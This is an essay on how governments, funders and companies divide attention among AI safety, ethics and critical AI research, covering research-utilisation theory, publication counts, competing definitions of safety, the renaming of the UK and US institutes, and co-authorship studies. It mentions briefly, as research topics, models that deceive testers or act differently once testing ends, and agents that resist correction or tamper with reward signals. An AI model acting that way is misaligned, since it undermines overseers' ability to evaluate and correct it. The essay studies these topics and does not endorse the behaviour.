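# Which AI Research Decision-Makers Fund and Heed, and Why

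## The research, the decision-makers and the ways of measuring attention

Tens of thousands of papers have been written on the harms of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, foundations and companies fund some of this research and act on much less of it. They have limited attention, meaning the time, money and agenda space they can give to a subject, and how they divide it helps determine which harms get tests, rules and budgets. "Decision-maker" here means any person or body that can fund research or act on it.

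The research falls roughly into three groups. AI safety research is mostly technical work on keeping AI systems reliable, controllable and free of catastrophic effects, though researchers dispute where the field ends. They ask, for example, whether a model that behaves well in testing will still do so once it can tell that the test is over. AI ethics research deals with fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects that AI systems already have. A typical study might test whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. Critical AI research comes mainly from the social sciences and humanities. Researchers in this group ask who gains power from AI, what labour it requires, what environmental damage it causes, and whether its promoters' claims are accurate. They might ask who is accountable to benefit claimants when a welfare office leaves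 its decisions to a vendor's software.

These bodies of research overlap. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, point out that ethics researchers working on transparency and safety researchers working on interpretability both want to see inside opaque systems. Accountability, an ethics topic, has a counterpart in safety research called scalable oversight, which concerns how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check.

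Many studies also merge the last two bodies of research. Roytburg and Miller, for example, trace AI ethics back to critical theory and to science and technology studies, but sort the literature into only "safety" and "ethics". A finding about "AI ethics" may therefore rest mostly on statistical work on biased data, and might not apply to research on labour or corporate power.

### Who decides, and how work drops out

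Foundations and public funding agencies control grants, so they influence which projects start. Legislators write laws and approve budgets. Regulators turn those laws into detailed rules and choose which rules to enforce first. Other officials buy AI systems for government, draft guidance and choose which papers ministers see. Company leaders set research budgets, control outsiders' access to their models and decide which internal results to make public.

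A project has to get past several of these people before it changes anything. Somebody defines it as relevant, a funder pays for it, and the researchers publish. Then somebody takes the result to an official, who may cite it and, more rarely, act on it. A project can fail at any of these steps, so someone who looks only at the research that officials cite cannot tell whether the missing work failed to persuade officials or never found a funder.

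The best numbers on such losses come from outside AI. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) reports a 1998 survey that asked social scientists at 55 Canadian universities what had become of their research from the previous five years. Of the 1,229 who gave usable answers, 361 (29%) rarely or never passed their results on to practitioners. Another 68 passed on results that practitioners did not read or understand, and 170 more had work that was understood but not cited. About a third (412) reached the final stage, saying that their results had led to practical applications.

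That third is probably too high, because the researchers were judging their own influence and an answer of "sometimes" counted as success. The ladder also begins with finished research, so it leaves out research that was never funded.

Still, the pattern is interesting. The largest single loss came before any practitioner had a chance to say no. Choosing topics to suit users' needs made no significant difference at any rung, whereas the users' receptivity helped at every rung but the last. (Landry and colleagues measured receptivity through the researchers' own perceptions, and a scholar whose work gets used will naturally think well of the users, so the arrow may partly run the other way.)

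Research does not always move through the steps in this order. An agency may commission a study, in which case officials are involved before the research begins. AI researchers often release preprints, papers made public before peer review, so an official can read one months before a journal accepts it. Carol Weiss, the American scholar whose work underlies most later study of the subject, observed that the same currents of thought influence what policymakers worry about, what funders favour and what researchers study. A topic can therefore become popular with funders because officials are already talking about it.

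### What it means to use research

In the 1960s the US government asked Weiss to evaluate a programme of the War on Poverty. She delivered three volumes and heard nothing back, as Dale (2003) recounts in *In Conversation*. She tried to explain that silence in much of her later work. Her 1979 article, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises, distinguished seven meanings of "using" research. Later scholars, notably Pelz, reworked her typology. *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making* lists the three types that researchers now study most.

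Instrumental use means that a finding changes a decision. In a hypothetical case, a city council cancels its contract for a face-recognition system because of an audit of the system's error rates.

Conceptual use, which Weiss called "enlightenment", changes how someone sees a problem without any particular decision depending on it. For example, legislators who saw chatbots as a consumer protection issue might read several papers on models that deceive their testers and come to think that an inspector should examine chatbots before release.

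In symbolic use, decision-makers cite research to support a decision they have already made. For example, a ministry that has ruled out new AI legislation for trade reasons might look for a paper that plays down the risks and quote it in the press release.

Symbolic use differs from instrumental and conceptual use largely in its timing. *Organisational capacity and its relationship to research use*, a study of six Australian health agencies, places instrumental and conceptual use before the decision and symbolic use, which it calls "tactical", after it. All three can result in the same citation in the finished document. Symbolic use is not always a sham, because an official who has made up her mind for other reasons may still need honest evidence to persuade colleagues. *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking* adds a fourth type, imposed use, in which an official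 turns to research because the organisation's procedures require it.

Weiss thought instrumental use was rare because it requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an outcome that depends at least partly on information. The findings must also be clear and well supported, arrive while the decision is still open, and not run against strong political interests. She judged that most studies have no discernible effect on policy and that the exceptions mostly affect low-level decisions. By 2003 she could point Dale to at least three environmental laws that Ukraine had passed because of research, but she still called such cases uncommon. *Carrie Conaway recommends "Research for policy's sake"* quotes a 1977 passage in which Weiss wrote that officials use research less to reach solutions than to "orient themselves to problems".

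Studies disagree about which uses are most common in practice. *Type, frequency and purpose of information used to inform public health policy* reports that staff in the agencies it studied used research mainly conceptually, and more often instrumentally than symbolically. *Revisiting interaction in knowledge translation* cites early work that found symbolic use far more common than instrumental use. Organisations seem to differ in their habits, and neither result necessarily holds for AI policy. But Weiss's warning about conceptual use does apply. Nothing filters the ideas that spread this way, so wrong generalisations spread as easily as right ones, and sensational findings can displace important ones.

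### Measures of attention

Money is the most direct measure of attention. Many public and philanthropic grants are recorded, but company research budgets are mostly private. Papers can partly stand in for budgets, though they are evidence of output rather than spending. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six universities.

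Acknowledgements in papers are another source of evidence. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a search of safety papers from three large machine-learning conferences. In 120 of them the authors thanked Open Philanthropy, a foundation; the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, got 10 mentions. These counts show who funded the work but not how much they gave. Even complete funding records would miss an official who spends six months on a subject without funding it, and they wouldn't show whether funders read the reports they paid for.

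Meetings are a second measure of attention. Public registers, where they exist, show which researchers and lobbyists met with decision-makers, but they seldom record what anyone said and they omit phone calls. Invitations to testify before a committee or join an advisory panel are easier to count, but they are better evidence of standing than of persuasion, since a committee chair may well invite a witness because she already knows his views.

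Policy citations, which are references to research papers in documents written in or for government, are the easiest sign of attention to count in bulk. But they are an uncertain sign of influence. *Does citation matter?* (2018), a case study of Australian obesity policy by Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues, found that officials cite work that did not sway them and use other work without citing it.

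By "influence", most people mean a changed decision, which is the hardest of these things to establish. *Looking both ways* (Newson, King and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 144 studies that tried to establish it for health research. About half mostly started with a piece of research and traced its effects forward. This keeps the focus on a particular study, but research is usually one factor among many in a decision, its effects may take years to appear, and nobody can rerun those years without the study to see what would have happened. The other half mostly started with a policy and traced its origins back. These studies give a more realistic picture of how officials decide, but they often can't show what any single paper contributed.

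### Neglect, and how large the literature is

None of these measures alone can show that decision-makers neglect a subject. Suppose that officials cite 100 safety papers and 20 critical AI research papers in a year. If the two literatures are the same size, a critical paper is one-fifth as likely to be cited as a safety paper. But if there are ten times as many safety papers, a critical paper is twice as likely to be cited. Showing neglect therefore requires comparing the attention a subject gets with both how much research exists on it and how much harm is at stake.

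The broadest count of AI research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *Research Almanac*, in the edition online in August 2026, covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. It gives no worldwide totals for AI safety or for AI as a whole, but its country figures imply them. ETO's *AI safety* page gives the United States 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. For AI as a whole, ETO gives China 459,932 articles, or 25%, which implies about 1.84 million worldwide. AI safety is therefore roughly 3% of AI research.

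ETO earlier put AI safety's share of AI research at 2%, in two reports. *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. The rise from 2% to 3% may partly reflect real growth in the field's share, but ETO also improved its underlying data and expanded its classification of research fields, as its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains. The older figure was also imprecise, since 30,000 of the 1.2 million articles in ETO's *The state of global AI research* is 2.5%.

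The definition behind the 3% matters more than the exact figure. ETO's *How we define AI safety* uses a deliberately broad definition that covers work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes robustness, explainability and alignment with human intentions, and also undesired bias, which many people would class as AI ethics. It excludes philosophical argument about what fairness is, most policy research, and studies of indirect effects, such as whether widespread AI might destabilise governments, so a good deal of critical AI research must fall outside it. The 3% is therefore neither the share of research on catastrophic risk nor the share on AI's harms in general.

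The method adds some error of its own, and ETO calls the results estimates. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then built keyword rules and other heuristics to predict relevance, kept those that were right at least 74% of the time, and used them to train a classifier that sorted the remaining articles.

The count also omits articles published only in Chinese, which makes national comparisons risky. Safety makes up about 4.5% of American AI research and 1.5% of Chinese AI research on these figures, but they don't show how much of the gap is due to that omission. ETO also leaves out unpublished research. Microsoft's 326 safety articles are 7% of its published AI articles, more than double the general share, but that may not reflect how Microsoft spent its money.

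A narrower definition of safety does not always give a smaller share. For the LessWrong post on machine-learning research, a language model sorted all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading conferences from 2019 on, putting fairness and explainability in separate classes from safety. Safety made up 4.2% of the total, rising from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, when only two of the conferences had taken place. Much of the difference from ETO's figure arises because the post covers three elite conferences on machine-learning methods, while ETO covers every English-language article on AI, about a tenth of which concern medicine. According to the post, much safety work also appears in preprints, reports and blog posts, which its count misses.

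No count comparable to ETO's exists for the second baseline, the harm at stake. When the 2% figure first appeared, Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* presented it as raising questions about public and private priorities. Whether 2% or 3% is too little depends on what one expects AI to do. Someone who sees a serious chance of catastrophe will find either number alarmingly low, while someone more worried about wrongful arrests and welfare errors will want to know how much of the 3% concerns those, which ETO's total does not show.

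## How the definition of AI safety sorts research

Before ETO's staff could count AI safety articles, they had to decide which articles qualified. Funders and officials also decide what counts as AI safety when they write a call for grants or an institute's remit. Researchers whose subject falls outside the definition may lose funding or may never get to speak to decision-makers.

### What groups gain by drawing a line

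In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) asked how people separate science from other activities in practice, rather than taking up the old philosophical question of what makes science unique. For example, education administrators put chemistry on the curriculum and leave out alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Gieryn called scientists' efforts to draw this line boundary-work. In public, they credit science with whichever qualities distinguish it from what they want to exclude.

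Scientists can use the boundary they draw around science to win authority and money from another profession. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall wanted more public support for science, but he had to compete with the clergy, who had power over education, and with engineers, whom many Britons credited with the Industrial Revolution. He described science as practical and empirical when arguing against the clergy, and as a noble, theoretical pursuit that needed no practical use when arguing against the engineers. Science has all of these qualities, so Gieryn did not accuse Tyndall of bad faith for choosing the ones that distinguished it from the rival he was facing.

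A boundary can also keep competitors inside a field from getting jobs and places to speak, even when the field adopts some of their ideas. Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh dismissed phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal character, as pseudo-science. George Combe, its best-known local advocate, failed to get the university's chair of logic, and phrenologists could not use the lecture halls of the School of Arts. Yet scientists took some phrenological ideas into physiological psychology without admitting Combe to their community.

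Scientists also draw boundaries to protect their independence. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to restrict the circulation of research that might help the Soviet military. A National Academy of Sciences panel answered in 1982 that basic university research was distinct from technology and had contributed very little to the leaks. But the panel stressed that technology owed much to basic research when it wanted to remind legislators why science deserved support.

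Gieryn expected the same tactics in disputes between disciplines and specialties, and the dispute over AI safety fits his account well. Ministers and agency heads complicate this dispute because they also define what counts as AI safety and tie budgets to their definitions.

### The simple view and the usage that conflicts with it

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a simple definition, the Safety Conception. A research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. A project to reduce discrimination by hiring tools would count, and so would one to prevent AI from helping terrorists make a pathogen.

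Many people in the field would say they agree. But philosophers distinguish the concept people believe they are applying from the one that governs their judgements, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in AI safety the two differ. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for instance, defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future). The Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, lists as its foremost reason for existing that powerful misaligned AI may pose the greatest risk our civilisation has ever faced.

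Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this narrower usage the Catastrophic Conception. It marginalizes research on bias, toxic output, misinformation, privacy, economic harm and environmental damage, as well as technical work on the smaller failures of current systems.

Other researchers hold the Engineering Conception, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce them. Research on inputs designed to make a model err fits easily. But this definition, if applied strictly, excludes much of the theory behind fears of catastrophe, such as Nick Bostrom's argument that agents with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources. It also excludes philosophical work on alignment and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train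 them. Theorists of superintelligence therefore lose standing under this definition, as bias researchers do when safety means preventing catastrophe.

The Safety Conception also excludes some research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally questions about reducing harm, and that accountability mainly serves justice for people whom AI systems have already harmed. Safety researchers also assume that an outcome is harmful and measurable, so scholars who dispute whether fairness can be measured may fall outside the field. Even this generous definition therefore covers most AI ethics research but leaves out a good part of critical AI research. It can also divide research on a single subject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count the private concentration of power among AI's harms, so the definition would cover a study of the damage done by a dominant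 AI company, but probably not a study of what could ever entitle that company to such power.

Their first argument for the Safety Conception is that it explains why the work everyone already recognises as AI safety belongs together. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. The properties of a language model's training data cause it to produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions, and anyone who assigns these problems to different fields will miss the common cause.

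The other argument for the broad definition is that it would reduce more harm. If safety means only preventing catastrophe, funders will pass over projects on present harms without weighing their merits, and officials will not consult the people who understand those harms. Two teams might run nearly the same experiment on a current model, yet only the team that connects its results to future systems would get credit for safety research. Researchers who already worry about catastrophe are the most likely to make that connection. Under the narrow definition, companies could also talk about distant dangers while resisting effective regulation.

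Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and safety funders to consider proposals that don't mention catastrophe.

### Priorities in a field that covers every harm

An obvious worry is that a field responsible for every harm would neglect the worst ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that their definition only removes the automatic priority of catastrophic risk. If work on catastrophe does more to reduce harm than the alternatives, it will still come first. (They suspect that it won't, but the definition does not depend on that.)

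This is logically right, because a definition determines which projects are eligible but not how to rank them. In practice, though, the reply assumes a great deal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare an imaginary community that ranks projects purely by expected harm reduction with communities that do so under an added restriction. The first community is almost bound to do at least as well as the others, because they stipulate that it ranks projects well.

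A real grant panel would find this much harder. It might have to compare an audit that would probably prevent a few hundred wrongful benefit refusals with an experiment that might slightly reduce the chance of a disaster, when its members' estimates of that chance differ by a factor of a thousand. Without an agreed estimate, they may well fall back on reputation or split the money evenly. Members of a narrower field avoid that argument and can judge each other's work by shared standards.

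No single field needs to cover every harm. Health ministries and foundations, not cancer researchers, weigh cancer research against malaria control. AI safety and AI ethics could likewise set their own priorities, as long as someone above them compares the two. Problems arise when a minister asks for AI safety experts and mistakes their agenda for a complete list of AI's harms. That is a good reason to invite both kinds of expert, but a much weaker reason to merge their fields.

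In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) favour "critical bridging", in which the two camps engage with their tensions and pay particular attention to problems that connect them. The alternatives they describe are open confrontation, disengagement, and coexistence in separate compartments.

A broad definition of AI safety can attract support. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey in which 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The later survey described safety as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, and the paper cautions that the surveys' different definitions might explain the rise. Few researchers would oppose more robust systems, so their answers are weak evidence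 of which safety projects they would fund.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", meaning something that different communities can share without agreeing on its exact meaning. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treated discrimination as a matter of safety, whereas SB 1047, California's 2024 bill, dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. A developer could satisfy either document and still violate the other. Wang thinks this looseness helps groups collaborate, and cites President Biden's executive order on AI, in which safety seemed to cover everything from civil rights to biosecurity. An agency that is short of money still needs some other basis for choosing between those subjects.

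Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that broadening the meaning of "safety" has brought both benefits and costs for policy, industry and research, but they decline to judge whether it is progress. Some critics distrust the word even in its broader sense. In November 2023 US Vice President Kamala Harris said that policymakers must address threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, observed that she had still based policy on "safe AI". The complaint has some force for critical AI research. If a scholar's main conclusion is that a welfare office should not automate its decisions at all, a programme to make the automation safe is based on the opposite assumption.

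### What researchers publish as AI safety

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had earlier tried to find out how broad the field already was. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, on 1 November 2023. They looked for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. They found 2,666 papers, then added 117 by following references from 11 influential works to catch important preprints. They kept 383 after dropping papers that were not mainly about AI, showed no clear concern with making AI safe, or applied only to one narrow domain.

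They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, the errors a model makes when its data are mislabelled, corrupted or unusual. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring and included research on explaining how a model reaches its outputs. The third dealt with misspecification, in which designers misunderstand what a system needs to do. The smallest group dealt with "undesirable behavior", such as agents that resist correction or tamper with their own reward signals, and included the papers on malevolent superintelligence.

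According to Kasirzadeh's *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), only "a very small fraction" of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and the rest concerned engineering and cybersecurity. About two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce some risk.

The search method partly explains this result. "Robust" is a standard term in machine learning for methods that tolerate bad data, so the search was bound to find many papers on noise. Much of the research on catastrophic risk appears in preprints and on forums, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge their review mostly misses. A paper can also bear on catastrophe without mentioning extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh placed work on AI systems whose goals conflict with human preferences under "lack of control enforcement", so the small "undesirable behavior" group is a poor measure of how much alignment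 research they found.

The search terms also left out "fairness" and "bias", so the review cannot show how much AI ethics research would count as AI safety under a broad definition. The sample is old, and the field has grown since.

Still, the review shows that many engineers publish research on making AI safe without mentioning extinction. Kasirzadeh wants legislators to use this finding, since they can write rules against observable failures without first agreeing about superintelligence. Some people object that talk of extinction usefully focuses attention and funding. Kasirzadeh replies that this focus becomes counterproductive when it crowds out other approaches, and that visible short-term successes could sustain support for long-term work.

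Unlike Harding and Kirk-Giannini, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh present AI safety as an extension of the safety practices of aviation, medicine and nuclear power, which is close to the Engineering Conception. They do not apply that conception strictly, since they kept philosophical papers in their sample. But a funder who took the comparison with aviation literally could turn down both a theorist of superintelligence and a sociologist.

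The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, had argued for breadth on different grounds two years earlier, in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). The UK had just put £100 million into a new Foundation Model Taskforce. Lazar and Nelson noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems.

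Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* explains that researchers taking this approach should consider an AI system's risks in the context of the social systems around it. For example, an engineer who measures the error rate of a benefits algorithm would also need to know whether claimants can appeal, and whether the staff who hear appeals ever overrule the software.

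### How governments redrew the line

The British taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity's complete loss of control over AI.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a name it still had in 2026. The government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would study how people could use AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

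Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had always had. That is hard to reconcile with the official remit announced in 2023, but it may be a fairer description of what the staff actually did. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since its launch, also said that it had focused on security from the start, and Meyer (2025), in Fortune, described only a "partial focus" on societal risks. Either way, a minister has less to explain if he presents a new boundary as the old one.

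Kyle's list covers both present and possible future harms. Criminals already use AI to commit fraud, and Kyle also included the possibility that AI models might themselves become dangerous, citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Officials can describe every subject on the list as a threat to national security or a crime. On those terms, researchers who study loss of control could keep their place, but those who study discrimination could not.

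The bias researchers kept some government support but lost their claim on the institute that tests the leading companies' models. In his letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle assigned their subject to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds work on bias and discrimination, and to his department's work on AI assurance.

The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced the renamed institute's first grant fund, which offered researchers up to £200,000 each for work on the subjects that remained. These included protecting critical industries, preventing misuse, and ensuring oversight and control of highly capable systems. A researcher worried about losing control of AI could apply under the last of these, but one studying hiring discrimination would have had difficulty fitting the description.

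Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was one of the critics in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute, an American group critical of the industry, took a different approach in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). It objected to the use of frontier models in defence partly because the models' own cyber vulnerabilities could threaten national security. This was a shrewd way to place its concern within the agency's remit, since officials can't dismiss a complaint about security as another programme's business as easily as they can a complaint about fairness.

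American officials changed their terminology in the same year. The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. In 2024, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini note, the institute described its purpose as helping to understand and mitigate risks from advanced AI. In early 2025 NIST revised its agreement with the institute's outside research partners, removing references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness and asking partners to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". In June 2025 the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

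The British government had moved bias to another programme, while NIST kept the word "bias" but changed its meaning. Researchers who test models for political slant could now present their work as a federal priority. Those who test whether a model treats women or black applicants worse lost official wording they could have cited in a grant proposal. Researchers who study whether AI could help someone build a weapon kept their standing in both countries, though in Washington they had reason to stop calling the subject "safety".

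## How separate the research communities are

A minister who moves research on bias out of a safety institute may be separating people who seldom worked together anyway. An official who consults safety researchers or ethics researchers can easily find the other group if the two often write papers together, but otherwise has to know that both groups exist and invite each of them.

### Who writes papers with whom

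Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the gap by looking at co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They searched these for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". Nearly 12,000 papers contained at least one. They then used a language model to discard papers whose main contribution lay outside both fields, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

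Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 makes a paper purely safety, 0 makes it purely ethics, and anything in between makes it mixed. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. But they labelled authors by pooling the scores of all their papers, and of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 27% were purely safety, 22% were purely ethics, and 51% were mixed, meaning they had used the vocabulary of both fields.

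Roytburg and Miller then linked any two of these authors who had written a paper together. They measured homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate, as the share of links that joined authors in the same category. That share was 83.1%.

Whether the reported 83.1% is high depends on what random mixing would produce. With three categories, two authors picked at random would match 0.27² + 0.22² + 0.51² = 38% of the time. But the published figures fit a calculation with only two categories. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of the links involving a safety author stay within safety, and that 68.2% of those involving an ethics author stay within ethics. So for every link between the fields, there are 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. If there are no other links, 4.91 of every 5.91 stay within a field, which is 83.1%. With two groups of roughly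 equal size, random mixing would give about 50%.

The calculation must have included the mixed authors, because a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never be linked under these rules. Their joint paper would have to contain only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. Every link between the two fields must therefore involve at least one mixed author, and the calculation apparently assigned those authors to whichever field they were closer to. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between authors who focus exclusively on one field, which is hard to reconcile with their own count, in which most of the authors do not.

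The method itself also creates some homophily. Each paper gives the same keywords to all its co-authors, and an author with two papers gets much of her label from each. Co-authors would therefore tend to have matching labels even if they had chosen each other at random.

Roytburg and Miller compared their network with two kinds of randomised network, one with the safety and ethics labels shuffled among the authors and one with the links rewired but each author's number of links unchanged. They report that homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either, but they don't give the figures for the random versions. Shuffling the labels also breaks the connection between an author's label and papers, so it cannot correct for the built-in resemblance. The researchers do sort themselves to some degree, but 83.1% overstates how much.

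### A few well-connected people

Roytburg and Miller also claim in their abstract that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the underlying table counts authors rather than papers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety authors to ethics authors, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of these chains.

The same share was 86.4% in randomised networks with shuffled labels and 77.0% in those with rewired links, so the observed figure is less alarming than it sounds. A few prolific people connect most of this network, whatever they work on.

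Roytburg and Miller next deleted the best-connected authors to see how fragile the connections were. The real network was no more fragile than the two randomised ones. After 100 deletions, the share of its chains that ran through the top 1% of authors fell from 58.0% to zero. They concluded that exchange between the fields depends on a handful of individuals, but the share fell to zero in both randomised networks too. After 200 deletions, the top 5% still carried 50.8% of the chains in the real network, against 47.5% and 18.3% in the randomised ones.

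A better sign that the most prolific authors matter is that deleting them raised homophily, which reached 90.7% after 400 deletions. They evidently work across the two fields more than their colleagues do. An official who wants one adviser familiar with both fields should probably look among them.

The gap in distances between authors is also smaller than the abstract suggests. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, whereas Roytburg and Miller would expect 21.5% if the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are that close, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety authors. An ethics author is thus slightly more likely to be within five links of a safety author than of another ethics author. Much of the apparent gap arises because ethics authors are loosely connected to everyone, including each other.

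A smaller map of AI safety alone, made by social science doctoral students, supports the same conclusion. It links the 1,815 people who wrote 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, and over 95% of them belong to a single connected group. Fewer than 10% had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter who did the most to connect other authors. Universities were more central to the network than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though those companies published the most papers.

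The students presented this data as provisional and asked readers to correct it. They had chosen the papers by hand, partly from reading lists popular within the field, and early readers objected that the selection missed much of the work from fellowship programmes. If the pattern holds, though, reliance on a few connectors is normal within AI safety, so it is poor evidence of a special rift between safety and ethics.

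### What the keywords and conferences miss

Keywords are a crude way to tell the fields apart. Roytburg and Miller's safety list includes "explainability", "testing" and "validation", and their ethics list includes "AI regulation" and "misinformation". A study of whether loan applicants understand the reasons for a refusal could count as safety, while a paper on licensing the most powerful models could count as ethics. A fairness paper containing the word "validation" counts as mixed. When Roytburg and Miller tried the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the false-positive rate was 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They added the language model for this reason, but it only removed irrelevant papers and did not correct the labels of the rest.

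They also left out preprints, because these have not passed peer review and many would be counted twice when they later appeared at conferences. This is reasonable for most of machine learning, but it excludes a lot of AI safety research. The missing safety authors may well be the furthest from ethics, in which case the true gap is wider. The network also omits critical AI researchers such as sociologists who publish in books and sociology journals, so it cannot show how far they are from either group.

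Researchers can also influence each other without writing papers together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at whether the two fields discuss each other's ideas, in a collection of 3,555 papers that does include preprints. They took the ethics papers from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, and the safety papers from their earlier review and from 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns.

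By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Only 59 papers counted as critical bridging, and another 32 attacked the other field outright. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to make such attacks, for example by arguing that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

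The 95.4% may overstate the separation, because a paper that cites the other field in passing still counts as disengaged. A researcher who improves a method for detecting unusual inputs has little reason to discuss racial justice, and most specialised papers are probably disengaged from most neighbouring fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not compare these two fields with another pair. They checked the model's scores against their own on 272 papers. Agreement was modest at first and became substantial only after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

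Their evidence on where the two fields meet is more useful. About a third of both the bridging papers and the hostile papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones, and the pattern was similar for methods of teaching a system human preferences. Some authors used a safety technique to ask whose values a system should follow, while others denied that anyone could combine disputed values into a single target. A fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness against attack, but none of the bridging or hostile papers did. So a funder who wants the fields to argue productively would do better to bring them together on values than on robustness.

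### What keeps the communities apart

Researchers' training affects what they accept as proof. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about research on human subjects, meaning any study that collects data directly from people, from a laboratory experiment to months of fieldwork. Of those surveyed, 32 were mainly technical researchers, 26 were sociotechnical researchers, 25 worked in governance and 10 were normative researchers (mostly philosophers and the like).

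Participants rated how useful various methods would be for studying four risks, among them the erosion of human skills and human extinction. In the statistical model's baseline case, sociotechnical researchers rated studies of people 0.74 points higher than alternatives such as automated tests. Technical researchers also favoured studies of people in that case, but by 0.32 points less. Everyone's preference was weaker for future risks. This makes sense, because fieldworkers can interview victims only after a harm has occurred, such as when a benefits system has wrongly refused people.

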